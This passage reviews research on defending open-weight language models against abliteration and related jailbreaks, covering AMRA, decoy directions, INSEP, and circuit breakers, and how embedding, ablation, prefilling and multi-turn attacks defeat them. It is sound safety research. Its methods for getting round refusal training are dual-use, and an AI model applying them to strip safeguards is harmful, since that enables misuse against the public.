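Extended-refusal fine-tuning has a related aim but does not include ablation or a metric in the loss. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that abliteration works so well because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one place. They had GPT-4o answer 4,289 harmful prompts with longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason. They mixed these examples with 5,711 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three small models. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, for example, a trained model explains what spoofing is before declining.

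After abliteration, the defended models still refused 92.7% of harmful requests (Llama-2-7B), 90.9% (Qwen2.5-3B) and 96.7% (Qwen2.5-1.5B), while the undefended versions refused 20.7%, 15.1% and 13.6%. Abu Shairah and colleagues re-estimated the direction on each defended model and chose the candidate that removed the most refusal while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent, so the attack did not fail because it used an outdated direction. The defense also made the attack more damaging to the model. Abliterating the defended Llama-2-7B cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.4 to 41.8, and 10.9% of its responses became incoherent. Some of the measured refusals may be incoherent responses, since the judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe, and a garbled answer is usually safe.

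The study tested only one attack, standard abliteration. Testing prefilling would also have been informative, because the training teaches a model to open with information about a harmful topic, and the opening an attacker prefills may look much the same.

The researchers attribute the result to the distance between the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts, which abliteration shrinks less in the defended models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the distance fell by 13.4% with the defense and 37.8% without it. But a larger distance doesn't reliably mean more refusal. In Llama-2-7B, the undefended model after abliteration had a distance of 83.28 and refused 20.7% of harmful requests, while the defended model before any attack had a distance of 74.64 and refused all of them. A developer who trained for distance alone could therefore choose the model that refuses less.

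### Misleading the attacker's estimate

The two remaining defenses leave refusal as it is and interfere with the attacker's search for it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, calls his method AMRA. It edits the weights once, without fine-tuning. In layers that matter for refusal, it finds the main directions $R$ along which a matrix $W$ writes differently for harmful and harmless prompts, and replaces the matrix with

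$$\tilde{W} = W + (A - R)^{\mathsf{T}} R W$$

The product $RW$ measures how much the matrix writes along each refusal direction. The edit subtracts that contribution and writes the same amount along a random vector from $A$, called the alias. Later layers could not use the alias as is, so AMRA also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they recover approximately the same input as before. Refusal then works as usual, but the difference between average activations no longer clearly identifies it.

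Truong tested one attack, standard ablation with a newly estimated direction. On a refusal score where higher means more refusal, the attacked Llama-3-8B scored 7.85 with AMRA and 5.69 without. The attack was not very effective on that model even without AMRA, lowering the score only from 10.03 to 5.69. On Gemma-2-9B, AMRA raised the score after the attack from −16.01 to −1.31, a large improvement but still negative, and accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. The search that set AMRA's parameters also used refusal after an attack as one of its objectives. The released weights still contain both the aliases and the corrections that translate them back, so an attacker might locate refusal by looking for the corrections, which Truong did not test.

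Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a false signal instead of hiding the true one. Their method (DDO) takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each neuron reads how far an activation lies along the refusal direction, a number $a$, and writes into a direction at right angles to it with strength proportional to

$$g_\beta(a) = \beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a)$$

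where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, an activation at $-2$ produces an output of about 0.5 and one at $4$ produces about 15.7. Harmful prompts therefore trigger a large decoy and harmless ones hardly any. When an attacker subtracts the averages, the decoy dominates the result. If it contributes five units to the difference for every unit from refusal, the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true direction is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.2. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of overlap, although it does not bound how often the model refuses.

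The decoy directions come from an optimization that includes a simulated attack. Each step re-estimates the refusal direction on the defended model, ablates it, and adjusts the decoys so that the ablation changes the output as little as possible. The training therefore aims to weaken the attack, which image-classifier researchers saw as a way for adversarial training to fail. Without an extra loss term for the first token, the model could also take an unwanted shortcut, satisfying the loss by starting to agree and then refusing mid-sentence, which did not lead to real refusals when it generated text.

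DDO's test results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On Llama-3-8B, standard ablation succeeded 85% of the time without the defense and 1.8% with it. Heretic, an open-source tool that automatically tries many edits and keeps the best, succeeded 88.7% of the time without the defense and 18% with it, after 200 trials. An adaptive attack that repeatedly re-estimates the direction and removes everything found so far succeeded up to 65% of the time against DDO, compared with 58% against the best of the trained defenses in the same study. The researchers present this as parity with defenses that take 30 to 450 times as much computation to optimize. That is fair, but both kinds of defense still fail on more than half of the requests under this attack.

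If a model has decoys, its refusal after standard ablation no longer shows how firmly refusal is built in, because the attack's low success rate reflects a bad estimate of the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues disclose the gap and limit their threat model to attackers who do no fine-tuning and have no copy of the original weights. AMRA also assumes that attackers lack the original weights, so neither defense can protect a model that its developer has already released.

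### Seven defenses under five attacks

Each of these papers used different models, prompts and judges. In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan made the broadest direct comparison. They applied seven defenses to eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and attacked each defended model in five ways. Three defenses, ReFAT, ART and AMRA, were designed to resist abliteration. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains against disturbances to the residual stream in general, and Booster is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The other two were Representation Rerouting and their own method, INSEP, which reduces separability.

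Four of the attacks edit the weights. Besides standard ablation and Heretic, they are affine concept editing and SOM ablation, which removes several local directions found by a clustering method. Prefilling was the fifth. Since both defense training and estimates of the direction vary by chance, the researchers crossed three training seeds with three attack seeds for standard ablation, affine editing and SOM ablation, and used the three training seeds alone for Heretic and prefilling. This gave 33 harm measurements for each defense on each model. A trained classifier scored the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 1, with the following averages on Qwen2.5-7B:

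| Defense | Standard ablation | Affine editing | SOM ablation | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 |
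| Representation Rerouting | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 |

ART's scores are consistent with a mix of real and fitted improvement. ART reduced the harm score by 0.641 under standard ablation, the attack closest to its training, but by only 0.249 under Heretic. Under SOM ablation and prefilling, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one. Obscurity, the gap defined earlier, was 0.046 without ART and 0.438 with it, which is how much an evaluator who ran only standard ablation would have understated the harm from the worst of the five attacks. The worst harm score among the five still fell from 0.847 to 0.598, so ART made this model somewhat harder to misuse.

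ReFAT did worse, lowering harm slightly under standard ablation, leaving Heretic's result unchanged and raising harm under the other three attacks. Averaged over the eight models, it scored 0.391 on the researchers' composite, which combines low harm with response quality, while the undefended models scored 0.469. It scored below the undefended model on five of the eight and above it on the other three, including Mistral-7B, which comes from a model family in the original ReFAT paper. AMRA's low harm is misleading because about half of its responses on Qwen2.5-7B were incoherent or did not address the question, so the defense had damaged the model.

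There are good reasons to doubt the ranking. Brugere and colleagues were comparing competitors with their own method, INSEP, whose default settings they chose using a hyperparameter search and tests of different training data. They ran the competitors at their published defaults and retrained them in their own framework instead of using released models. They ran ART alone, although its designers meant it to supplement another defense. Their attacks also estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training pool, and only INSEP had a training term for prefilling. The comparison left out extended refusal and DeepRefusal, which also has a prefilling term, as well as DDO, which came out after the evaluation. It also didn't include an attacker who re-optimizes the direction on the defended model, so its results are harder to compare with the adaptive result for DDO.

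Tuning explains some of the difference. In the researchers' hyperparameter search on Qwen2.5-7B, most methods improved on their default composite scores, by up to 0.32. The best competing model, a version of Representation Rerouting, reached 0.763, below INSEP's lowest score of 0.776. The search score included some of the attacks, so none of the methods' scores are held-out test results.

The caveats weaken comparisons between defenses more than comparisons between attacks on the same defense. Poor settings might explain why ART scored badly overall, but they don't explain the 0.438 gap between standard ablation and Heretic, because both attacks targeted the same trained models. Heretic's greater strength doesn't explain the gap either, because the two attacks did almost equal harm to the undefended model. ART's training must have protected against something specific to standard ablation.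 Per-attack results for one 7B model can't show how often this happens, although DDO's results on Llama-3-8B worsen in the same order as the attacker becomes more thorough.

### Do newer models resist abliteration?

Later safety training might unintentionally make models harder to abliterate if it spreads refusal more widely. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is a newer editing method whose creator reported that standard abliteration easily removes refusals from older models but often fails on the latest ones. ARA does not estimate a refusal direction. It adjusts each targeted weight matrix so that its outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs fixed.

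In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (November 2026) tested the claim on five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer model, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. The models in four of the pairs had about 22 to 32 billion parameters. Young used Heretic to edit each model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA. Each method had the same prompts, 100 search trials, and a limit on how much the edit could alter ordinary output. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. More remaining refusals meant that refusal was harder to remove under these limits.

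Refusal was not consistently harder to remove from newer models. Their refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors' after direction-based removal, and from 26 points lower to 34 points higher after ARA. Only OLMo's increase under direction-based methods clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase came from a set of malicious-code prompts that Young had compiled, and it reversed on the public benchmarks. ARA lost less effectiveness than the direction-based methods on the newer Gemma and OLMo models and more on Qwen, but these comparisons use only one ARA run per model.

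Young discusses, but does not test, several possible reasons why a newer model might resist ablation. Its developers may have used training that makes refusal survive ablation, as ReFAT and DeepRefusal do, or refusal may occupy more directions. In another study, adversarial safety training of one 7B model moved refusal to an earlier layer without increasing its number of dimensions, which is evidence against the second explanation. The cause may also be unrelated to how the model represents refusal. In some newer architectures, normalization after each block lets part of the ablated direction back into the residual stream. Later layers can also compensate for a damaged one, and the prompts used to estimate the refusal direction may contaminate the estimate.

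These alternatives matter for anyone who reads high refusal after abliteration as a sign of deep safety training, because a change in architecture could produce the same result. They also matter for defenses that use aliases or decoys to mislead the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. ARA doesn't estimate a direction, and none of the six defense papers tested against it.

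## Did rerouting harmful representations make models as robust as first reported?

Refusal after ablation measures the model's behavior, whereas representation distance measures only how far training has moved its activations. A defense trained on representation distance therefore assumes that moving the activations prevents harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built Representation Rerouting, the defense in the comparisons above, on that assumption. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reported that it withstood even an attacker who can feed arbitrary vectors into the model. Other researchers overturned that claim in July 2024, but much of the rest of the evaluation has held up.

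### What the loss rewards

A model trained to refuse harmful requests or withstand particular attacks can still produce harmful answers if someone finds another way to elicit them. Zou and colleagues reasoned that every successful attack must put the model into internal states that produce harmful text, so developers could disrupt those states without anticipating the attack. They also expected long answers to be easier to defend, because the attacker has to keep control throughout the answer.

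Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety restrictions. It excludes anything that closely resembles the test requests in HarmBench. Llama-3 already refuses the kind of harmful requests in this set, which makes the harmful states hard to elicit, so for this model the researchers also included harmful answers without the requests that led to them. That change cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.

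Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the activation of the original, frozen model on some text and $\mathbf{h}'$ the activation of the model in training on the same text. The rerouting loss applies to the circuit breaker set and the retain loss to the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}'}{\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}'\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}'\|_2$$

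The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. Before training, the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. It falls to 0.5 when training has turned the activation by 60 degrees, and to 0 at 90 degrees. Past 90 degrees the cosine is negative and ReLU replaces it with zero, so turning the activation further does not reduce the loss.

Over $T$ training steps, the weight on each loss changes with the step number $t$:

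$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

The constant $\alpha$ was 10 for Llama-3-8B, so the rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight near 0, and both end at 5. The early steps can therefore move the harmful activations a long way before the retain loss restores ordinary behavior. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

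A perfect score means that, on the circuit breaker texts, the activations at two layers are at right angles to their original directions. The loss does not measure what the model writes or specify where the activations should go. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at a right angle to any given one. The layers after 20 have no adapters and receive activations unlike those they were trained on. This probably explains why attacked models tend to begin a harmful answer and then produce meaningless text instead of refusing.

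The researchers confirmed that the loss changed the model's representations as intended. When they prefilled Llama-3-8B's answer with the opening of a recipe for an illegal drug, the cosines dropped from layer 10 onward while the model was still reading the prefilled words. They also tried pushing activations toward a random vector. This worked less well on Llama-3, where one version had an average attack success rate of 9.7% and two others did not converge. On Mistral-7B, a random target gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (7.1 against 7.5). They chose the cosine loss as the best balance.

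### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests without an attack and under nine attacks. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN are prompt attacks described earlier. The activation attack steers a model's activations along a direction linked to refusal, much as ablation does. A model converts each input token into a vector before the first layer, and the input embedding attack optimizes such vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to any word. The table gives attack success rates in percent for a selection of the tests.

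| Attack | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Steered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The loss contains no simulated attack, so these gains are against attacks the models weren't trained on, although the researchers chose the training settings using a fixed set of HarmBench attack prompts. R2D2, an earlier version of Mistral-7B trained specifically against GCG, held GCG's success rate to 7.8%, lower than rerouting did, but prefilling succeeded against it 46.9% of the time. Rerouting had little effect on ordinary use. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, and refusals of harmless requests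 rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

Zou and colleagues' own work showed some signs that the protection was limited. When they trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model best resisted requests from its own category, and its protection against other categories depended on how close they were to the training data. They also restricted their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message.

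The same paper introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines rerouting with other methods for controlling representations. In the evaluation, the attack on input embeddings succeeded against Cygnet 7.9% of the time, and no other attack succeeded.

### A stronger attack on the input embeddings

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the embedding results suspiciously good, because an attacker who can set the input vectors to any value has almost total control over the input. In other domains, such unconstrained attacks should always succeed. They therefore made three changes and reran the attack on the two models Zou and colleagues released, using the original code and evaluation script.

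The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so they replaced its optimizer with signed gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. They also started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of placeholder letters. These two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral-7B and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3-8B. Finally, they had the model answer at intervals during the search, up to 20 times per request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The success rate was then 100% on both models. They did no further tuning.

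The last change makes it easier for an attack to succeed, since one harmful answer in 20 is enough. This looser count suits an attacker who runs the model on their own computer, because they can generate as many answers as they like and keep the best. Schwinn and Geisler also checked samples of the automatic judgments by hand. They found three false negatives and one false positive, which was on a request where other answers were harmful, so the judge probably did not inflate the result.

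The attack also reached 100% on three undefended models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. This comparison is indirect because none of them is the undefended version of a rerouted model. But the weaker original attack succeeded 92.1% and 80.4% of the time on the true undefended versions, and the stronger one would probably do at least as well. Rerouting therefore seems to give no protection that this measure can detect against an attacker who can set the input vectors freely.

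The difference between the worst case and the worst measured result, called obscurity, was far larger for the defended models than for the undefended ones in the original evaluation. The most successful attack reached 91.2% on the undefended Llama-3-8B, so the evaluation could have understated the worst case by at most 8.8 points. On the rerouted model, the highest figure was 9.6%, which is 90.4 points below the actual worst case of 100%.

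Both sets of researchers regard the embedding attack as unrealistically strong in many settings. Schwinn and Geisler consider it relevant mainly to open models, because users of proprietary models can send only text. They also recommend it as a sanity check, because a developer who measures high robustness against an unconstrained attack should suspect the measurement. The released rerouted models have open weights, so attackers could use it on them. Zou and colleagues helped with the re-evaluation, which used their published code and models.

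Zou and colleagues reported that rerouting cut the success rate of adversarial images against a vision-language model from 91.0% to 14.3%. Schwinn and Geisler did not rerun this attack, which also follows a gradient through a continuous input but can change each pixel only by a limited amount. The earlier mistake gives some reason to want a stronger test of this result.

### Fixed attacks on text

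Later tests have still found that rerouting lowers the success rates of many automated text attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a generator that produces many adversarial suffixes, the strings that GCG appends to a request. Its developers trained a rerouted Llama-2-7B-Chat with the published scripts and tried 200 suffixes per request. The attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests in their test set and 10 of the 520 in AdvBench, another benchmark. However, they had optimized the generator against the undefended Llama-2, so the attack was transferred and didn't adapt to rerouting. They suspected that the few successes came from suffixes whose internal representations differed from those in the circuit breaker training set.

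Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) provide more independent support in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. On the released rerouted Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 0.6% of the time, and SAA, which combines a prompt template with a suffix found by random search, succeeded 1.6% of the time. On the seven other models in their study, SAA's success rate ranged from 57.9% to 94.3%.

A success rate may also overstate what an attacker gains. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that one adaptive prompt attack often beats circuit breakers according to HarmBench's judge, but that the later parts of the answers often stutter so badly that they are mostly unusable. Schwinn and Geisler used the same judge and did not grade quality. Even when rerouted and undefended models both answer 100% of requests, their StrongREJECT scores might differ.

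### People and longer conversations

Rerouting did much worse when the attacker could hold a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers, who test systems by attacking them, to extract answers to 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people tried each request, each for at most 30 minutes, using only a chat window. They attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including a rerouted one and Cygnet.

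Human red teamers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of requests. On the three defended models with open weights, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. They succeeded more often against Cygnet than against plain rerouting, although Cygnet had done better in the automated tests. A ranking of defenses based on automated attacks may therefore reverse when the attackers are human.

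Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures too closely, since the people had several turns and could choose how random the answers were. The study shows that determined people can get past rerouting without access to the weights, but it had no undefended model for comparison, so it can't show how much harder rerouting made this.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), tested both Llama-3-8B and its rerouted version against Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocuous questions and leads the model step by step toward a harmful answer. A second language model ran the conversations, making 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the rerouted one, a much smaller gap than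 in the single-turn tests.

The average also hides large differences between goals. Rerouting cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for a manual on making petrol bombs, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email. For converting a firearm, the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. With so few attempts per goal, some of this variation is chance. The automatic scores were also sometimes inconsistent with the researchers' own definition of success, so they checked the five conversations they later analyzed by hand.

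That analysis examined the rerouted model's activations at layer 20, where training had applied the rerouting loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell whether an activation came from the circuit breaker set or the retain set, and it was right for 99.9% of activations from unseen examples. They then applied it to the harmful answers that Crescendo had obtained. The classifier marked many more of an answer's tokens as harmful when the answer followed a direct request for it than when it followed the full conversation, where the classifier marked most tokens as benign. Rerouting acts on activations that resemble the harmful ones in training, and by the end of these conversations most activations no longer did.

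The researchers add that the classifier may be detecting some difference between the training texts and the conversations other than harmfulness. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt separability as a measure of depth, because the scores were nearly perfect for both the rerouted model and the undefended Llama-3 and so didn't distinguish them. The same kind of classifier reached 99.7% on the undefended model, read at its last layer, although that model had been about ten times as vulnerable as the rerouted one across Zou and colleagues' tests.

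### Removing several directions

In the original tests, attacks that steered activations along refusal-related directions succeeded only 6.2% of the time on the rerouted Mistral-7B. Piras and colleagues tried a more thorough attack of this kind, the SOM ablation that Brugere and colleagues later included in their comparison. It fits 16 points to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts, spread across the whole cloud of activations rather than its center. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives 16 candidate directions, and an automated search looks for the combination of two to seven whose removal makes the model answer most often.

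On the rerouted Mistral-7B, removing a single direction succeeded on 5.0% of 159 HarmBench requests, and removing five succeeded on 25.8%. Removing six or seven succeeded less often, probably because the search had more combinations to cover and did not find the best ones. The 25.8% is a lower limit on what this kind of attack can achieve. The increase from 5.0% also shows that some of the apparent protection against ablation came from testing only one direction.

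Rerouting still held up better than ordinary safety training. The best attack combinations succeeded about a quarter of the time against the rerouted model, compared with 59.1% to 96.3% on the other seven models in the study, although these did not include the undefended Mistral-7B. Brugere and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the attack as breaking rerouting. The versions they retrained themselves behaved inconsistently across base models. Rerouting barely changed the harm scores on Qwen2.5-7B. On a Mistral-7B model it lowered average harm to 0.011, but only 62.1% of the responses were coherent.

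### Successors

Most later versions of rerouting keep the idea but measure distance differently. Representation Bending (RepBend), a 2025 method, replaces the cosine with the ordinary distance between old and new activations, as the contrastive-learning paper explains, and adds a term that makes harmful representations resemble one another. This change affects what an optimizer can exploit. If training multiplied an activation by ten without turning it, the cosine would stay at 1 and the rerouting score would not improve, but the ordinary distance would grow to nine times the activation's original length. A model might improve the distance score this way without separating harmful content from anything else, unless the other terms in the loss prevent it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention X-Boundary, a 2025 method that modifies the rerouting losses with the stated aim of protecting against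 multi-turn jailbreaks, the weakness that the human tests had exposed.

The re-evaluation has also influenced how researchers test related defenses. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, cite it as part of the standard that any new representation-based defense should meet, and they attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, considers circuit breakers promising but calls for tests in which the attacker targets the representations directly.

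### A Goodhart effect or a weak first test?

The original evaluation seems to have missed the failure on input embeddings mainly because its attack was weak. Training did not simulate the embedding attack, so it put no direct pressure on the model to make that attack fail. Two small repairs to the attack's search recovered more than half of the requests. If the original evaluation had used the stronger attack, Zou and colleagues would have seen the weakness before publication, whatever the rerouting loss had reached.

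The weak attack worked on the undefended models but failed after rerouting. Training may have distorted the gradients that the attack follows, so a crude optimizer failed where a better one succeeded. Rerouting would then have unintentionally produced some of the gradient obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers. It is also possible that harmful answers did become harder to reach, but that an unconstrained attacker has enough freedom to reach them anyway. Schwinn and Geisler's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

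The multi-turn results come closer to a fitted metric, since the loss improved activations on the circuit breaker texts but added only about ten points of protection against Crescendo. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the undefended Llama-3 also represented the harmful answers as more benign when more of the conversation preceded them. The model had this weakness before rerouting, so the multi-turn failure does not look like a Goodhart effect.

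Measuring the cosine during successful attacks would settle this directly. If it stays near 1, the model is still using its old harmful activations, which the training never reached, so a wider circuit breaker set should help. If it is near 0 and the model still writes a usable harmful answer, distance from the old activations no longer implies safety, and pushing activations further away would not help. The Crescendo results point toward the first case, because the activations lay near the benign examples that training had tried to leave alone. Schwinn and Geisler reported success rates but not cosines for the embedding attack, so the question remains open there.

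## What happens when the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is trained away?

Representation Rerouting moves a model's activations away from their original positions, but an attacker can still compare the new activations on harmful prompts with those on harmless ones. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues proposed in the same paper that tested seven defenses, trains the model to make this comparison less useful. If training brings the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts together and blurs the remaining gap, abliteration should remove a direction that has little to do with refusal. The researchers also measured how training changed the activations, both along the targeted direction and along others, which makes INSEP a good case for distinguishing a fitted metric from a real gain in robustness.

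### How the training works

INSEP trains on the separability ratio defined earlier, the squared gap between the harmful and harmless averages along the refusal direction divided by the sum of the variances. It computes the ratio at each layer from activations at the last token of the prompt. It recomputes the direction at every training step from the prompts in use, as an attacker would after each update. By default, the separability term $d(\theta)$ uses only the layer with the highest ratio, since an attacker would probably choose that one.

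An adversarial step selects the prompts used in the calculation. The program draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. To choose them, it whitens the activations (rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction) and finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the average harmless one. It must fix this axis before choosing prompts because activations have more dimensions than the batch has prompts, so some direction would separate any two groups perfectly.

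Brugere and colleagues argue that the most separable 64 prompts of a class are always next to each other along the whitened axis. Each class then has only 65 candidate groups, so the program can check all 4,225 pairs instead of about $10^{37}$ subsets per class. However, the program uses this axis only to select prompts. The loss measures separability along the difference in means, and nothing penalizes separation along the whitened axis.

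The easiest way to make harmful and harmless prompts look alike is to stop treating them differently, which would destroy refusal. The full loss therefore includes three terms that preserve behavior:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_d \frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda_c \mathcal{C}(\theta) + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}(\theta)$$

Dividing $d(\theta)$ by its value before training, $d(\theta_0)$, puts it on a scale comparable to the other terms. $\mathcal{R}$ is low when the model still gives the original model's refusals to harmful prompts, and $\mathcal{C}$ is low when it still gives the original answers to harmless ones. Both leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so training doesn't reinforce its mistakes. $\mathcal{P}$ rewards a refusal after a compliant opening, which the program picks at random from a pool of 86 openings such as "Sure,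 here is". The default weights are 4 for the separability and refusal terms and 2 for the other two.

Training takes 150 steps and changes only a small adapter. The harmful prompts come from three public benchmarks. The researchers expanded them from 1,627 to 5,056 by paraphrasing them and by translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back, because a loss on separability only affects the kinds of prompts used in training.

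### How two groups can overlap in one direction and not in another

Harmful and harmless prompts can be almost inseparable along one direction and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an activation has only two features, which vary independently. Harmful prompts average 0.2 higher than harmless ones on the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, and 0.1 higher on the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The group means are therefore only 0.1 standard deviations apart on the first feature but 10 standard deviations apart on the second.

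The difference in means is the vector $(0.2, 0.1)$, which has a length of 0.224. That is also the gap between the groups along this direction. Most of the first feature's large spread carries over, giving a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.01^2}$, or about 1.79. The separation in units of standard deviation, usually written $d'$, is therefore

$$d' = \frac{0.224}{1.79} \approx 0.125$$

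If the features are normally distributed, a random harmful prompt would score higher than a random harmless one along the difference in means only about 54% of the time. But on the second feature alone, the group means are ten standard deviations apart, so the groups hardly ever overlap. The best combination of the two features relies almost entirely on the second and also has a $d'$ of about 10. When the groups have equal spread, INSEP's ratio is half the square of $d'$, so it would be 0.008 along the difference in means and 50 along the best direction.

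The example also shows that training might not have to change much to lower $d'$. If the first feature had also started with a spread of 0.01, $d'$ along the difference in means would have been 22. Widening that one spread to 2 lowers $d'$ to 0.125, although neither average has moved and the second feature is just as informative.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the two directions the filter and the pattern. The filter is the direction from which a classifier can read a concept most easily, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Whitening yields the filter, while the difference in means, which abliteration removes, estimates the pattern.

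INSEP could have eliminated linear separation only by making the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts identical. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average. Any remaining difference between the averages gives some linear classifier an advantage, which is large if the difference extends into a direction where activations vary little.

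The theorem also complicates the case for INSEP. An attacker who knew the exact difference in means could subtract it and make the averages identical at that layer and token, however small the difference was. If the model still refused, its refusal would have to rely on another layer or token, or on a difference that no linear classifier can detect. The model might also keep refusing because the attacker's estimate of the difference was inexact, so it matters how accurate that estimate remains after training.

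### What changed inside the model

At layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues estimated each direction from 864 prompts per group and scored it on other prompts. Ranking accuracy (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful prompt lies farther along a direction than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measurement at layer 8 | Undefended | With INSEP |
|---|---|---|
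| Squared distance between the group averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| Ranking accuracy along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| Ranking accuracy along the whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The distance between averages fell about tenfold, from 2.25 to 0.22. The researchers describe a fall of two orders of magnitude, but their figure is the squared distance. The ranking accuracy of 0.488 is the lowest they report for the default amount of training. Three defended models in another test scored between 0.53 and 0.59, so a weak signal usually remains.

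Ranking accuracy and the distance between averages can also disagree. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still tend to rank one above the other. Suppose every harmful prompt scores 1, while nine harmless prompts in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 10. Both groups average 1, but a harmful prompt outranks a harmless one 90% of the time. INSEP's results are more convincing because both measures fell.

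Training lowered the loss both by narrowing the gap between harmful and harmless prompts and by widening the spread. In four models with different random seeds, the average gap along the difference in means fell from 2.13 to 0.09, and the standard deviation rose from 0.39 to 1.33. As a result, $d'$ dropped from 5.40 to 0.08. The groups remained separable along other directions, even with six times as much training. After 900 steps, the best linear classifier still had a ranking accuracy of 0.996. Classifiers with curved boundaries also separated the groups in the defended models, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 on ordinary activations and at least 0.997 on whitened ones.

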